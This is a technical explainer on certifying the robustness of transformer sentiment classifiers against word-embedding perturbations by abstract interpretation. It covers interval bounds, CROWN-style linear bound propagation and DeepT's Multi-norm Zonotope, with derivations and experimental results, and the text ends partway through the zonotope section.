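# Certifying the robustness of transformer language models by abstract interpretation: DeepT, related methods and their scaling limits

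## What does it mean to certify a transformer against changes to its word embeddings?

Robustness certification is a branch of formal verification that aims to prove mathematically that a neural network gives the same answer for every input in some region, usually a small neighborhood of one known input. For networks that classify text, the region lies in the space of word embeddings, the vectors of real numbers that represent words inside the network. A certifier starts from a sentence that the network classifies correctly, lets the vectors of one or more words vary within a fixed distance of their original values, and tries to prove that the predicted class stays the same for every such change.

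Most current language models are transformers. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) published what was, to their knowledge, the first verification method for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) then presented DeepT in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*. DeepT encloses the possible embeddings in a geometric shape called a Multi-norm Zonotope. Both methods pass an enclosure of the whole region through the network, and the enclosure becomes looser along the way. Later work has mostly aimed to reduce that looseness.

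### The classifier

The transformers that these methods handle are encoders, which read a whole sentence at once and, in this use, return a score for each of a few classes. A sentence of $n$ words enters as a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows, where row $i$ is the embedding $x^{(i)}$ of word $i$. Each encoder layer multiplies $X$ by three learned matrices to get queries $Q = XW_Q$, keys $K = XW_K$ and values $V = XW_V$. The attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of row $i$ of $Q$ and row $j$ of $K$, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of these rows. The softmax function replaces each score $s_j$ in a row by $\exp(s_j)/\sum_k \exp(s_k)$, which gives positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses these weights to average the rows of $V$:

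$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

A layer has several attention heads, which run this computation side by side with their own learned matrices, and it joins their outputs. Residual addition then adds the layer's input back onto the attention output, and layer normalization recenters and rescales each row (verification studies often simplify this step). The result passes through a feed-forward network, a pair of fully connected layers with the activation function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, followed by another residual addition and normalization. After the last encoder layer, a pooling step reduces the $n$ rows to one vector, either by averaging them or by keeping only the row of a special classification token. A linear map turns that vector into one score per class, the logit, and the largest logit decides the prediction. In essentially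 the notation of Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, a network of $N$ layers is

$$f(X)=\mathrm{Pool}\big((F\circ A)^N(X)\big),$$

$$A(X)=\mathrm{Norm}\big(\mathrm{Attention}(XW_Q,XW_K,XW_V)+X\big),\qquad F(Y)=\mathrm{Norm}\big(\mathrm{FFN}(Y)+Y\big).$$

Attention makes transformers harder to verify than the networks that earlier verifiers could handle. In a plain feed-forward network, every nonlinear step is a function of a single number. Attention multiplies queries by keys and softmax weights by values, and both factors in each product change with the input. Every output position also depends on every input position, so a change to one word affects all the others within one layer. Shi and colleagues call these difficulties cross-nonlinearity and cross-position dependency.

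### The property to prove

Let $X_0$ be the original sentence, $c$ its correct class and $P$ the set of positions whose embeddings may vary. Shi and colleagues define the input region as

$$S_\epsilon=\{X:\ \|x^{(i)}-x_0^{(i)}\|_p\le\epsilon \text{ for } i\in P,\quad x^{(i)}=x_0^{(i)} \text{ for } i\notin P\}.$$

Each selected word has its own ball, and all the balls have the same radius $\epsilon$. The norm $p$ determines their shape. In an $\ell_1$ ball, the absolute changes to the coordinates add up to at most $\epsilon$. In an $\ell_2$ ball, the Euclidean distance from the original vector is at most $\epsilon$. In an $\ell_\infty$ ball, each coordinate may change by up to $\epsilon$, independently of the others.

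The network is robust on this region if the smallest margin between the correct logit and any other is positive:

$$\delta_\epsilon=\min_{X\in S_\epsilon}\ \min_{j\neq c}\big(f_c(X)-f_j(X)\big)>0.$$

A certified radius is hard to interpret without knowing its norm. For the same $\epsilon$, the $\ell_1$ ball lies inside the $\ell_2$ ball, which lies inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball, and the differences are large in high dimensions. With 256 coordinates, for example, a corner of the $\ell_\infty$ ball is at Euclidean distance $16\epsilon$ from the center. On one small sentiment classifier, Shi and colleagues certified average radii of 2.689 in $\ell_1$, 0.454 in $\ell_2$ and 0.036 in $\ell_\infty$. Because these radii use different norms, the largest is not necessarily the strongest result.

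The property concerns vectors, and most points in such a ball are not the embedding of any word. The number of words also stays fixed, so the region can cover the substitution of one word for another. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that it cannot cover insertions or deletions.

### Why tests and attacks cannot prove it

Running a network on many inputs is the usual way to check it, but Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that this guarantees nothing about the inputs that weren't tested. Here, infinitely many inputs remain untested. Even if the network labels a million random points from $S_\epsilon$ correctly, it may mislabel other points between them.

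An adversarial attack is a more targeted test that searches the region for a point where the margin is negative, for instance by following the gradient of the margin downward. Finding such a point disproves the property. If the search fails, such a point may still exist, so an attack can refute robustness but cannot prove it. Shi and colleagues used a brute-force attack that replaced a word with every other word in the vocabulary. Among the replacements that changed the predicted label, they recorded the one whose embedding was closest to the original word's. This method covers every word but does not test the vectors between their embeddings. It also scales poorly to several positions, since the number of combinations is the vocabulary size raised to the number of words replaced.

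Given enough time, complete methods can compute $\delta_\epsilon$ exactly. They search exhaustively, using satisfiability solvers, mixed integer programming or branch and bound. But the exact problem is NP-hard even for simple feed-forward ReLU networks, so the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows faster than any polynomial in the network's size. For transformers of practical size, researchers have mostly looked for a lower bound on $\delta_\epsilon$ instead.

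### Proof by over-approximation

Abstract interpretation supplies such bounds. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in 1977 for the analysis of computer programs, and a neural network is, for this purpose, a long program without loops. The analyst first chooses an abstract domain, a family of shapes such as boxes that a computer can store with a few numbers each. A shape from this family encloses the input region. For every operation in the network there is then a rule, the abstract transformer (the name has nothing to do with the architecture), that takes a shape enclosing the operation's inputs and returns a shape enclosing its outputs. If $D$ is a shape, $\gamma(D)$ the set of points in it, $g$ the operation and $T$ the rule, the requirement is

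$$g(\gamma(D))\subseteq\gamma(T(D)).$$

A rule that meets this condition for every $D$ is sound. For boxes, a sound rule for the ReLU function turns an input range $[l,u]$ into $[\max(0,l),\max(0,u)]$, so $[-9,1]$ becomes $[0,1]$. Sound rules remain sound when applied in sequence, which makes the approach practical. Each rule needs to be proved sound only once, for its own operation, and the shape after the last layer then encloses every output that the network can produce on $S_\epsilon$.

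The verifier uses that final shape to compute a lower bound $\delta^L_\epsilon\le\delta_\epsilon$ on the true margin. If $\delta^L_\epsilon$ is positive, the verifier has proved the property for all the infinitely many points in the region. If $\delta^L_\epsilon$ is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive. Some embedding in the region may change the prediction, or the apparent violation may lie among outputs that the final shape contains but the network never produces, which Liu and colleagues call a false alarm. Such a verifier is sound, because it never certifies an unsafe region, but incomplete, because it may fail to certify a safe one. How often it fails depends on its precision, meaning how closely the shapes follow the true sets of values. Singh and colleagues describe verifier design as a trade-off between precision and computational resources, since tighter shapes take more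 numbers to store and more computation to update.

Soundness in this sense usually assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers round their results. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues list soundness with respect to floating-point arithmetic as a separate feature of their verifier for feed-forward, convolutional and residual networks. If a verifier lacks this feature, a rounding error could in principle invalidate its proof, which matters most when the certified margin is tiny.

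### Intervals and lost correlation

The box domain, which keeps one interval per number in the network, takes the least computation. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) illustrates its weakness with a network that has a single input $x$, one node that computes $-x$, and an output node that adds $x$ and $-x$. The output is always 0. When $x$ ranges over $[0,1]$, the interval for $-x$ is $[-1,0]$. Intervals are added by adding their lower ends and their upper ends, so the computed interval for the output is $[0-1,\ 1+0]=[-1,1]$.

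Every step was sound, and the true output does lie in $[-1,1]$. The bound is loose because intervals record the range of each value but not the fact that one is the negative of the other, so the result covers the sum of any two numbers from $[0,1]$ and $[-1,0]$. Domains that track this relation, including the zonotopes DeepT builds on, return exactly 0 here.

This pattern occurs throughout a transformer. Residual connections add $X$ to a function of $X$, and queries, keys and values all come from the same embeddings. In the softmax, each numerator also appears in its own denominator. With two scores that each range over $[-1,1]$, a softmax weight lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. Interval arithmetic bounds the numerator and denominator separately, so it gives an upper bound of about 3.7, even though a softmax weight can never exceed 1.

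Shi and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which pushes boxes through the network in this way, as their baseline on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences with sentiment labels. It certified an average radius of 0.00027 for a network of one layer, 0.00000038 for two layers and less than a billionth for three. Each extra layer shrank the radius by a factor of several hundred. The baseline's radii are also identical for the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, because the smallest box containing a ball of radius $\epsilon$ is the same for all three, so the shape of the region is lost before the first layer.

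### From a yes-or-no answer to a radius

A verifier tries to prove the property for one given $\epsilon$. To get a single measure of robustness, researchers use binary search to look for the largest $\epsilon$ at which the proof succeeds. The lower end of the search starts at $\epsilon=0$, where the region contains only the original sentence, which the network classifies correctly. The upper end starts at a larger value at which the verifier fails. Each step requires a full run of the verifier at the midpoint, which becomes the new lower end if the proof succeeds and the new upper end if it fails. After at most a few dozen steps the two ends nearly meet, and the lower end is the certified radius. A proof at that radius also covers every smaller radius, because smaller balls lie inside larger ones.

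The certified radius depends on the verifier as well as on the network. The network by itself has a true safe radius $\epsilon^*$, the point up to which no perturbation changes the prediction, which nobody can compute efficiently. Soundness puts every certified radius at or below $\epsilon^*$. Any successful attack lies at or above it, because the attack exhibits a vector at that distance which does change the prediction. For the one-layer SST network, with one perturbed word and the $\ell_2$ norm, the averages that Shi and colleagues report fall on the line as follows (distances not to scale):

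```
0 ---- 0.00027 ---------- 0.454 ---------- ε* ---------- 0.658 ----> ε
       certified          certified        true safe     nearest word
       with intervals     with linear      radius        that changes
                          bounds           (unknown)     the label
```

The linear bounds of Shi and colleagues certify a radius 69% as large as the distance to the nearest word that changes the prediction. The gap between a certificate and an attack always depends on both how loose the certificate is and how weak the attack is, and enumerating words is a weak attack on a continuous region. A vector that belongs to no word might change the prediction at a distance of 0.5, in which case the certified radius would be much closer to the true limit than 69%.

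Some evidence suggests that certified radii are informative even when they are loose. Shi and colleagues reasoned that a small radius marks a word to which the prediction is sensitive. They ranked the words of 100 SST sentences by radius, after dividing each radius by the length of the word's embedding. SST labels single words on a scale from 0 to 4, so a label's distance from the neutral value 2 is an independent measure of the word's importance. The average distance was 0.57 for the words with the smallest radii, against 0.47 for the words that a gradient method ranked as most important. The difference was larger for the words ranked least important, with an average of 0.01 for those with the largest radii and 0.40 for those chosen by the gradient method. The test used a one-layer network and assessed the order of the radii, not their size.

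### The usual test setting

Nearly all comparisons between methods use networks that classify the sentiment of a sentence as positive or negative. The data come from SST, with 67,349 training and 1,821 test examples, or from Yelp, a set of reviews with 560,000 training and 38,000 test examples. Shi and colleagues trained their own encoders with one to three layers, four attention heads, and a width of 256 in attention and 512 in the feed-forward part. These encoders reached an accuracy of 83 to 84% on SST and about 91.5% on Yelp. Shi and colleagues left out large pre-trained models such as BERT because the techniques of the time could not bound them tightly.

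In the main experiment, one word varies at a time. The verifier computes a radius for each position in the sentence. The reported results are the smallest radius and the average over positions, each averaged over ten correctly classified test sentences of at most 32 words. With only ten sentences, small differences between methods deserve little weight. In another experiment, two words vary together in sentences of at most 16 words. The average $\ell_2$ radius on the one-layer SST network was 0.229, about half the figure for one word.

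Later studies kept the format, which makes their radii easier to compare but limits what they can show. Liu and colleagues still perturb a single word on SST and Yelp, but now use 140 verification tasks per model and networks of up to six layers with eight heads and a width of 512. They also test TinyBERT, a compact pre-trained encoder with four layers. Six years after the first method, the networks are still small and choose between only two classes.

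## How do linear bounds carry an input region through a transformer?

Linear bound propagation keeps part of the dependence on the input that interval arithmetic discards. For every neuron $h(X)$ it finds two linear functions of the perturbed embeddings, one below the neuron's value and one above it:

$$\underline a\cdot x+\underline b\ \le\ h(X)\ \le\ \overline a\cdot x+\overline b\qquad\text{for all }X\in S_\epsilon,$$

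where $x$ joins the embeddings of the perturbed words into one vector. Linear functions can cancel, so the bound on $x+(-x)$ is exactly 0.

The best-known version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues developed for feed-forward networks in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). It bounds each activation function above and below with a line, then composes these bounds from layer to layer. This took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons. To extend CROWN to transformers, Shi and colleagues had to bound the products and divisions in attention and limit the computation that arises because attention links every position to every other.

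### Lines around functions of one number

Linear maps need no approximation, so the work lies in the nonlinear steps. Suppose the verifier already knows that the input $z$ of such a step lies in $[l,u]$. Shi and colleagues use these lines on that range:

| Function | Line above | Line below |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with $l<0<u$ | through both endpoints: $\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}$ | $0$ if $u<-l$, otherwise $z$ |
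| $\exp(z)$ | through both endpoints | tangent at $d=\min\left(\frac{l+u}{2},\ l+0.99\right)$ |
| $1/z$ with $l>0$ | through both endpoints | tangent at $\frac{l+u}{2}$ |

If the range of a ReLU input does not cross zero, the function is linear over that range and the bound is exact. Otherwise the lower bound is whichever line, $0$ or $z$, leaves less area between itself and the function. CROWN introduced this choice. Its predecessor required the upper and lower lines to be parallel, and Zhang and colleagues obtained certified bounds up to 26% larger by dropping that requirement.

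The exponential and the reciprocal are both convex on the relevant range, so a line through the endpoints lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. For the exponential, the tangent must also stay positive, because the softmax later divides by a sum of these values, and if the lower bound on that sum reached zero, its reciprocal would have no finite upper bound. At the left end of the range, $l$, the tangent at $d$ has the value $e^d(l-d+1)$, which is positive only if $d<l+1$. The tangent point is therefore capped at $l+0.99$, even when the midpoint, otherwise the natural choice, is larger.

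The cap keeps the bound finite, but the bound can still be loose. It loosens as the score width grows, where the score width is the length $u-l$ of the interval over which an attention score can vary. At the left end of this interval, the tangent's value is 99% of the true value $e^l$ for a score width of 0.2, 82% for a width of 1, and less than 3% for widths of 1.98 or more. If every score in a row is that wide and they can all reach their minimums together, the computed minimum of the softmax denominator is about 37 times too small, and the upper bound on its reciprocal is about 37 times too large. The method therefore works best when score widths stay well below 2.

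### Planes around a product

A product $xy$ of two varying numbers needs planes instead of lines. Let $x$ range over $[l_x,u_x]$ and $y$ over $[l_y,u_y]$. Both $x-l_x$ and $y-l_y$ are then non-negative, and so is their product:

$$(x-l_x)(y-l_y)=xy-l_y x-l_x y+l_x l_y\ \ge\ 0.$$

Moving everything except $xy$ to the other side gives a plane below the product. The distances to the other ends of the two ranges yield three more inequalities in the same way:

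$$
\begin{aligned}
(x-l_x)(y-l_y)\ge0 &\;\Rightarrow\; xy\ \ge\ l_y x+l_x y-l_x l_y,\\
(u_x-x)(u_y-y)\ge0 &\;\Rightarrow\; xy\ \ge\ u_y x+u_x y-u_x u_y,\\
(x-l_x)(u_y-y)\ge0 &\;\Rightarrow\; xy\ \le\ u_y x+l_x y-l_x u_y,\\
(u_x-x)(y-l_y)\ge0 &\;\Rightarrow\; xy\ \le\ l_y x+u_x y-u_x l_y.
\end{aligned}
$$

Shi and colleagues use the pair formed by the first and third lines. They also derived an alternative pair, formed by the second and fourth. *POPQORN* (2019), an earlier method for recurrent networks, searched for its bounding planes by gradient descent. That would be slow in a transformer, because attention consists largely of products, whereas each formula above takes a constant number of operations.

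Each plane touches the saddle-shaped surface $z=xy$ along two edges of the box. For $x\in[1,3]$ and $y\in[-1,1]$, the first lower plane is $-x+y+1$. It equals the product, $-1$, at the corner $(1,-1)$, but at $(3,1)$ it is $-1$ while the product is 3. The second lower plane, $x+3y-3$, is exact at $(3,1)$ but is $-5$ at $(1,-1)$. For both planes, the largest error is 4, the area of the box, and the average error over the box is a quarter of that.

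No plane below the product has a smaller average error. The average of any plane over the box equals its value at the center, which is also the mean of its values at the opposite corners $(l_x,u_y)$ and $(u_x,l_y)$. A valid lower plane can be no higher than the product at those two corners, and both lower planes reach it there. They therefore share the smallest possible mean gap,

$$\frac{(u_x-l_x)(u_y-l_y)}{4},$$

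and the same holds for the two upper planes. Because the gap contains the product of two widths, doubling both ranges makes it four times as large.

This optimality applies only to one product at a time and gives equal weight to every point in the box. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) object in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that a proof depends on the gap at the input where the margin is smallest, and the average gap may be a poor guide to that gap. The two pairs tie on average, so Shi and colleagues used the first. Later methods gain precision by combining them.

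### From scores to the output of attention

With these bounds, the verifier can bound the whole attention computation. In a model of width 256 with four equal heads, each attention score is a sum of 64 products. The verifier bounds each product by its planes, substitutes the linear bounds it already has for the query and key coordinates, and adds up the results, so the 64 gaps also add up.

The verifier then bounds the softmax in four steps: it bounds the exponential of each score between two lines, adds these bounds over the row to enclose the denominator, bounds the reciprocal of the denominator, and multiplies each exponential by that reciprocal using the planes for a product. Shi and colleagues avoided bounding the quotient $x/y$ directly. For a product, checking a candidate plane at the four corners of the box is enough, but a quotient can come closest to a plane away from the corners,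 which makes a closed formula harder to find.

Finally, the weights multiply the value vectors. Both can vary, so the verifier applies the product planes a third time and sums over all positions. This brings the number of approximations in a single attention layer to five: a product, an exponential, a reciprocal and two more products. None of them uses the fact that softmax weights add up to 1. The planes also let the numerator and the reciprocal of the denominator vary independently within their ranges, although both depend on the same scores. Later works, including *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, bound the softmax more directly.

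### Backward propagation

The bounds so far relate each operation to the one just before it. To reach the input, CROWN works backward from the neuron of interest. For the final answer this neuron is the margin $f_c(X)-f_j(X)$, treated as one extra output. Suppose the verifier has already bounded it from below by a linear function of some intermediate values $g_j=\sigma(z_j)$, with coefficients $\Lambda_j$ and a constant $\Delta$. It then replaces every $g_j$ by a line in $z_j$, and the sign of the coefficient decides which line keeps the result valid:

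$$\sum_j\Lambda_j g_j+\Delta\ \ge\ \sum_{\Lambda_j>0}\Lambda_j(\alpha^L_j z_j+\beta^L_j)+\sum_{\Lambda_j<0}\Lambda_j(\alpha^U_j z_j+\beta^U_j)+\Delta.$$

Here $\alpha^L_j z_j+\beta^L_j$ is the line below $\sigma$ and $\alpha^U_j z_j+\beta^U_j$ is the line above it. A lower bound uses the lower line where the coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative, because subtracting too much can only lower the result. For an upper bound, the choices swap. Substituting a linear map $z=Wg'+b$ changes the row of coefficients $\Lambda$ to $\Lambda W$ and adds $\Lambda b$ to the constant. The substitutions continue until only the input embeddings remain. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) keeps this framework, which needs one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound per neuron, and changes only those bounds.

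The lines around $\sigma$ depend on the range $[l,u]$ of its input, which the verifier must compute first. To do this, it goes through the network from the first operation to the last and starts a new backward pass at each one. Loose ranges early on lead to looser lines later, so errors compound with depth.

### From a linear function to a number

Once a bound is a linear function of the embeddings, its minimum over a norm ball has an exact formula. For one perturbed word with original embedding $x_0$,

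$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_p\le\epsilon}(a\cdot x+b)=a\cdot x_0+b-\epsilon\|a\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of $\|\cdot\|_p$. It is the $\ell_2$ norm of the coefficients for an $\ell_2$ ball, their $\ell_1$ norm for an $\ell_\infty$ ball, and their $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest absolute coefficient, for an $\ell_1$ ball. With $a=(3,4)$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the function can fall by up to 0.5 over the $\ell_2$ ball, 0.7 over the $\ell_\infty$ ball and 0.4 over the $\ell_1$ ball.

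If several words vary, each has its own ball and its own block of coefficients $a^{(i)}$, and the verifier subtracts $\epsilon\sum_{i\in P}\|a^{(i)}\|_q$. It uses this formula after every backward pass to obtain $l$ and $u$, and again at the end to obtain the lower bound $\delta^L_\epsilon$ on the margin. This step adds no looseness because the linear function attains its minimum at some point in the region.

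### The cost of attention, and the forward alternative

In a feed-forward part of a transformer, a neuron at position $i$ depends only on earlier neurons at the same position, but a backward pass that crosses an attention layer needs coefficients for all $n$ positions. Shi and colleagues divide the network into $m$ sub-layers, each a single kind of operation. Pure backward propagation requires a coefficient matrix for every pair of sub-layers and every pair of positions, or $O(m^2n^2)$ matrices. At a width of 256, each matrix holds 65,536 numbers, and a 32-word sentence has 1,024 pairs of positions.

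Forward propagation avoids these pairs by storing, for every neuron, the two linear functions of the perturbed embeddings and computing each sub-layer's functions from those of the previous one. Fixed words contribute only constants. The method needs $O(mn)$ matrices, whose size grows with the number of perturbed words, so the saving is greatest when few words vary.

The saving costs precision, as a small example shows. Let $x\in[-1,1]$ and $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with the lines $x\le h\le 0.5x+0.5$. The next layer computes $y_1=h+x$ and $y_2=h-x$, and the output is $y_1-y_2$, which always equals $2x$ and so ranges over $[-2,2]$. Backward propagation starts from $y_1-y_2$ and substitutes the definitions of $y_1$ and $y_2$. The two copies of $h$ cancel before any line replaces them, and the bound is exact. Forward propagation has already replaced $h$ when it reaches the output:

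$$2x\le y_1\le 1.5x+0.5,\qquad 0\le y_2\le 0.5-0.5x.$$

Subtracting the upper bound on $y_2$ from the lower bound on $y_1$ gives $2.5x-0.5$, which falls to $-3$ at $x=-1$. The computed range is $[-3,2]$.

Shi and colleagues explain the difference in similar terms for a feed-forward network. In forward propagation, each layer multiplies the gap between the upper and lower coefficients by the absolute values of the weights, so the gap can only accumulate. Backward propagation multiplies by the weights themselves, whose signs allow cancellation. They present this as a tendency and do not prove that backward bounds are always tighter.

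### The mixed scheme

Their main method uses forward propagation inside attention and backward propagation everywhere else. Later papers call it CROWN-BaF, for "backward and forward", and call the pure backward version CROWN-Backward. For each attention layer and the operations after it, the mixed scheme proceeds as follows:

1. It bounds the queries, keys and values by linear functions of the perturbed embeddings.
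2. It carries these functions forward through the scores, the softmax and the weighted sum, and stores the resulting bounds on the attention output.
3. For each later operation, it propagates backward as far as that attention output.
4. It then inserts the stored functions, again choosing the lower or upper one by the sign of each coefficient, and so reaches the input in one step.

No backward pass crosses an attention layer, so the matrices that link different positions are no longer needed. This reduces the total by a factor of $n$, to $O(m^2n)$. Terms can still cancel within the feed-forward parts, but not across attention layers.

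At first, every new architecture required its own derivation and code. Xu, Shi and colleagues generalized the forward and backward modes to any network that can be written as an acyclic graph of operations in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020). Their library derives the bounds automatically, much as machine learning software derives gradients. It also accepts input regions other than norm balls. For example, when each word may change only to one of its synonyms, the library minimizes the linear function with dynamic programming instead of the dual norm.

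### The experiments of 2020

Shi and colleagues compared the mixed scheme with interval bounds on networks of one to three layers. The networks' layer normalization omits division by the standard deviation, a step that would loosen the bounds considerably. The table gives average radii in the $\ell_2$ norm and the average distance to the nearest word that changes the prediction.

| Data and layers | Nearest such word | Intervals, one word | Linear bounds, one word | Linear bounds, two words |
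|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 1 | 0.658 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.229 |
| SST, 2 | 0.628 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.149 |
| SST, 3 | 0.590 | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.083 |
| Yelp, 1 | 1.005 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 0.290 |
| Yelp, 2 | 1.103 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 0.078 |
| Yelp, 3 | 1.090 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 0.035 |

The linear bounds certify radii more than a thousand times larger than intervals do at one layer, and at least a hundred million times larger at three. But from one layer to three, the radius they certify falls by a factor of 2.6 on SST and 6.7 on Yelp, while the distance to the nearest label-changing word shifts by about 10% or less. This drop is more likely due to looser bounds than to weaker networks, although a search over words cannot rule out that the deeper networks have more points between the words where the label changes.

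Shi and colleagues considered these gaps reasonable because attacks on feed-forward networks in earlier studies had succeeded at about ten times the certified radius. On SST, the average gap is below a factor of eight in all three norms. The gap for the three-layer Yelp network is larger than that earlier tenfold gap, at a factor of 15 in $\ell_2$, about 30 in $\ell_\infty$ and 53 in $\ell_1$.

With two perturbed words, the radii are 47% to 60% of those for one word. The dual-norm formula makes a ratio near one half plausible, because if the two words have coefficients of similar size, the subtracted term doubles and $\epsilon$ must halve to compensate. However, the two-word test used shorter sentences, so the columns are not strictly comparable.

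A separate experiment measured what the mixed scheme gives up. Pure backward propagation was so expensive that Shi and colleagues cut the hidden sizes of the networks by 75% and perturbed only one word. They ran all three schemes on an NVIDIA TITAN X graphics card. The $\ell_2$ results were:

| Scheme | Yelp: average radius | Yelp: seconds | SST: average radius | SST: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
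| Forward | 0.599 | 12.4 | 0.366 | 12.6 |
| Backward | 0.947 | 140.4 | 0.439 | 178.8 |
| Mixed | 0.946 | 26.0 | 0.439 | 24.3 |

Across all three norms, the mixed scheme was 5 to 7.5 times faster than pure backward propagation, and its average radii were at most 0.2% smaller. Forward propagation took roughly half the time of the mixed scheme, but the radii it certified were only 58 to 63% as large on Yelp and 81 to 83% as large on SST.

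On these small networks, the mixed scheme lost almost no precision. This may not hold for deeper ones, where more attention layers block cancellation. With DeepT, Bonaert and colleagues later reported average certified radii 28 times larger than the state of the art. Linear bounds nevertheless remained the standard baseline. In 2026, both Liu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues still compared their methods with that of Shi and colleagues.

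## How does DeepT represent a set of possible embeddings?

Like forward linear bounds, DeepT goes through the network once, from the embeddings to the logits. Forward linear bounds use two separate functions of the input for each neuron and don't track errors that neurons have in common. DeepT's zonotope uses one function per neuron plus explicit error terms, which several neurons can share. Errors with a common origin can then cancel later in the network, without a backward pass.

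### The classical zonotope

A zonotope describes $d$ values together:

$$x=c+B\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\in[-1,1]^m.$$

The vector $c$ is the center. Each noise symbol $\varepsilon_j$ is an unknown number between $-1$ and $1$ that has the same value wherever it appears, and column $j$ of the matrix $B$ holds its effect on each of the $d$ values. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) describes the resulting shape as the image of a box under an affine map, or equivalently as a sum of line segments. Albarghouthi traces the domain to Girard's 2005 work on systems that mix discrete and continuous behavior, and credits Gehr and colleagues with first using it on neural networks in 2018. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) still uses the classical form to certify fairness.

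Goubault and Putot (2015), in *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation of Numerical Programs and Systems*, give an example with two values:

$$x=20-4\varepsilon_1+2\varepsilon_3+3\varepsilon_4,\qquad y=10-2\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_4.$$

The range of each value is its center plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, so $x$ lies in $[11,29]$ and $y$ in $[6,14]$. From these intervals alone, $x-y$ could be anywhere in $[-3,23]$. Subtracting the two forms gives $10-2\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2+2\varepsilon_3+4\varepsilon_4$, which lies in $[1,19]$. This interval is shorter because part of the variation in $\varepsilon_1$ cancels.

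### Why a classical zonotope fits a norm ball poorly

A classical zonotope represents an $\ell_\infty$ ball exactly, with one noise symbol per coordinate, because each symbol varies independently. In an $\ell_2$ ball, a large change to one coordinate leaves less room for changes to the others, which independent symbols cannot express. The simplest zonotope that encloses an $\ell_2$ ball is the box around it.

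When the network takes a weighted sum of the coordinates, that box can overstate how far the sum moves. Here $r$ is the perturbation radius, since $\varepsilon$ now denotes noise symbols. Over an $\ell_2$ ball, a sum with weights $a$ can move by up to $r\|a\|_2$ from its central value, while over the box it can move by up to $r\|a\|_1$. With 256 coordinates and weights of equal size, the box's bound is 16 times the $\ell_2$ bound. Over an $\ell_1$ ball, the sum can move by at most $r\max_i|a_i|$, which the box overstates by a factor of 256 for these equal weights.

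A zonotope with more segments in more directions could approximate the $\ell_2$ ball more closely, but each segment adds a column to $B$. No zonotope exactly matches the $\ell_1$ ball in three or more dimensions, because the ball has triangular faces, while every face of a zonotope is symmetric about its own center.

### The Multi-norm Zonotope

Bonaert and colleagues designed the Multi-norm Zonotope for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ perturbations. It has a second kind of noise symbol:

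$$x=c+A\varphi+B\varepsilon,\qquad \|\varphi\|_p\le1,\quad \varepsilon_j\in[-1,1].$$

The symbols in $\varphi$ share a single norm constraint, while each $\varepsilon_j$ varies independently. For one perturbed word, the initial shape is $x_0+r\varphi$, with one $\varphi$ symbol per coordinate and no $\varepsilon$ symbols, and it equals the ball exactly. When $p=\infty$, both kinds of symbol have the same limits and the shape is a classical zonotope.

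One group of $\varphi$ symbols describes one ball. If $k$ words each vary within their own ball of radius $r$, a single group that covers all of them needs radius $k^{1/p}r$. For two words, the radius grows by 41% in $\ell_2$ and doubles in $\ell_1$. A separate norm constraint for each word would avoid this increase.

Constrained zonotopes also restrict the symbols, using linear equations or inequalities. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that affine layers leave these constraints unchanged. Finding the range of a value under them generally requires solving a linear program, whereas under a single norm constraint the range has a closed formula.

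To derive that formula, take one value $x_k=c_k+a\cdot\varphi+b\cdot\varepsilon$, where $a$ and $b$ are row $k$ of $A$ and of $B$. The first term, $a\cdot\varphi$, is a linear function over a norm ball, so its largest value is the dual norm $\|a\|_q$, as in linear bound propagation. The other term, $b\cdot\varepsilon$, is largest when every $\varepsilon_j$ takes the sign of its coefficient, which gives $\|b\|_1$. Since $\varphi$ and $\varepsilon$ vary independently, both terms can reach their extremes together:

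$$l_k=c_k-\|a\|_q-\|b\|_1,\qquad u_k=c_k+\|a\|_q+\|b\|_1.$$

These are the exact limits of $x_k$ within the shape. Any looseness comes from the shape itself.

As an example, take $p=2$ with

$$x_1=1+0.3\varphi_1,\qquad x_2=2+0.4\varphi_2.$$

The difference is $x_1-x_2=-1+0.3\varphi_1-0.4\varphi_2$. Its coefficients have Euclidean norm $\sqrt{0.09+0.16}=0.5$, so the difference lies in $[-1.5,-0.5]$. If the two symbols varied independently, the half-width would be $0.3+0.4=0.7$ and the range would be $[-1.7,-0.3]$. The shared constraint on $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ tightens the bound even though $x_1$ and $x_2$ have no symbol in common.

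### Affine steps and residual addition

An affine map acts on the center and the coefficients directly:

$$Wx+d=(Wc+d)+(WA)\varphi+(WB)\varepsilon.$$

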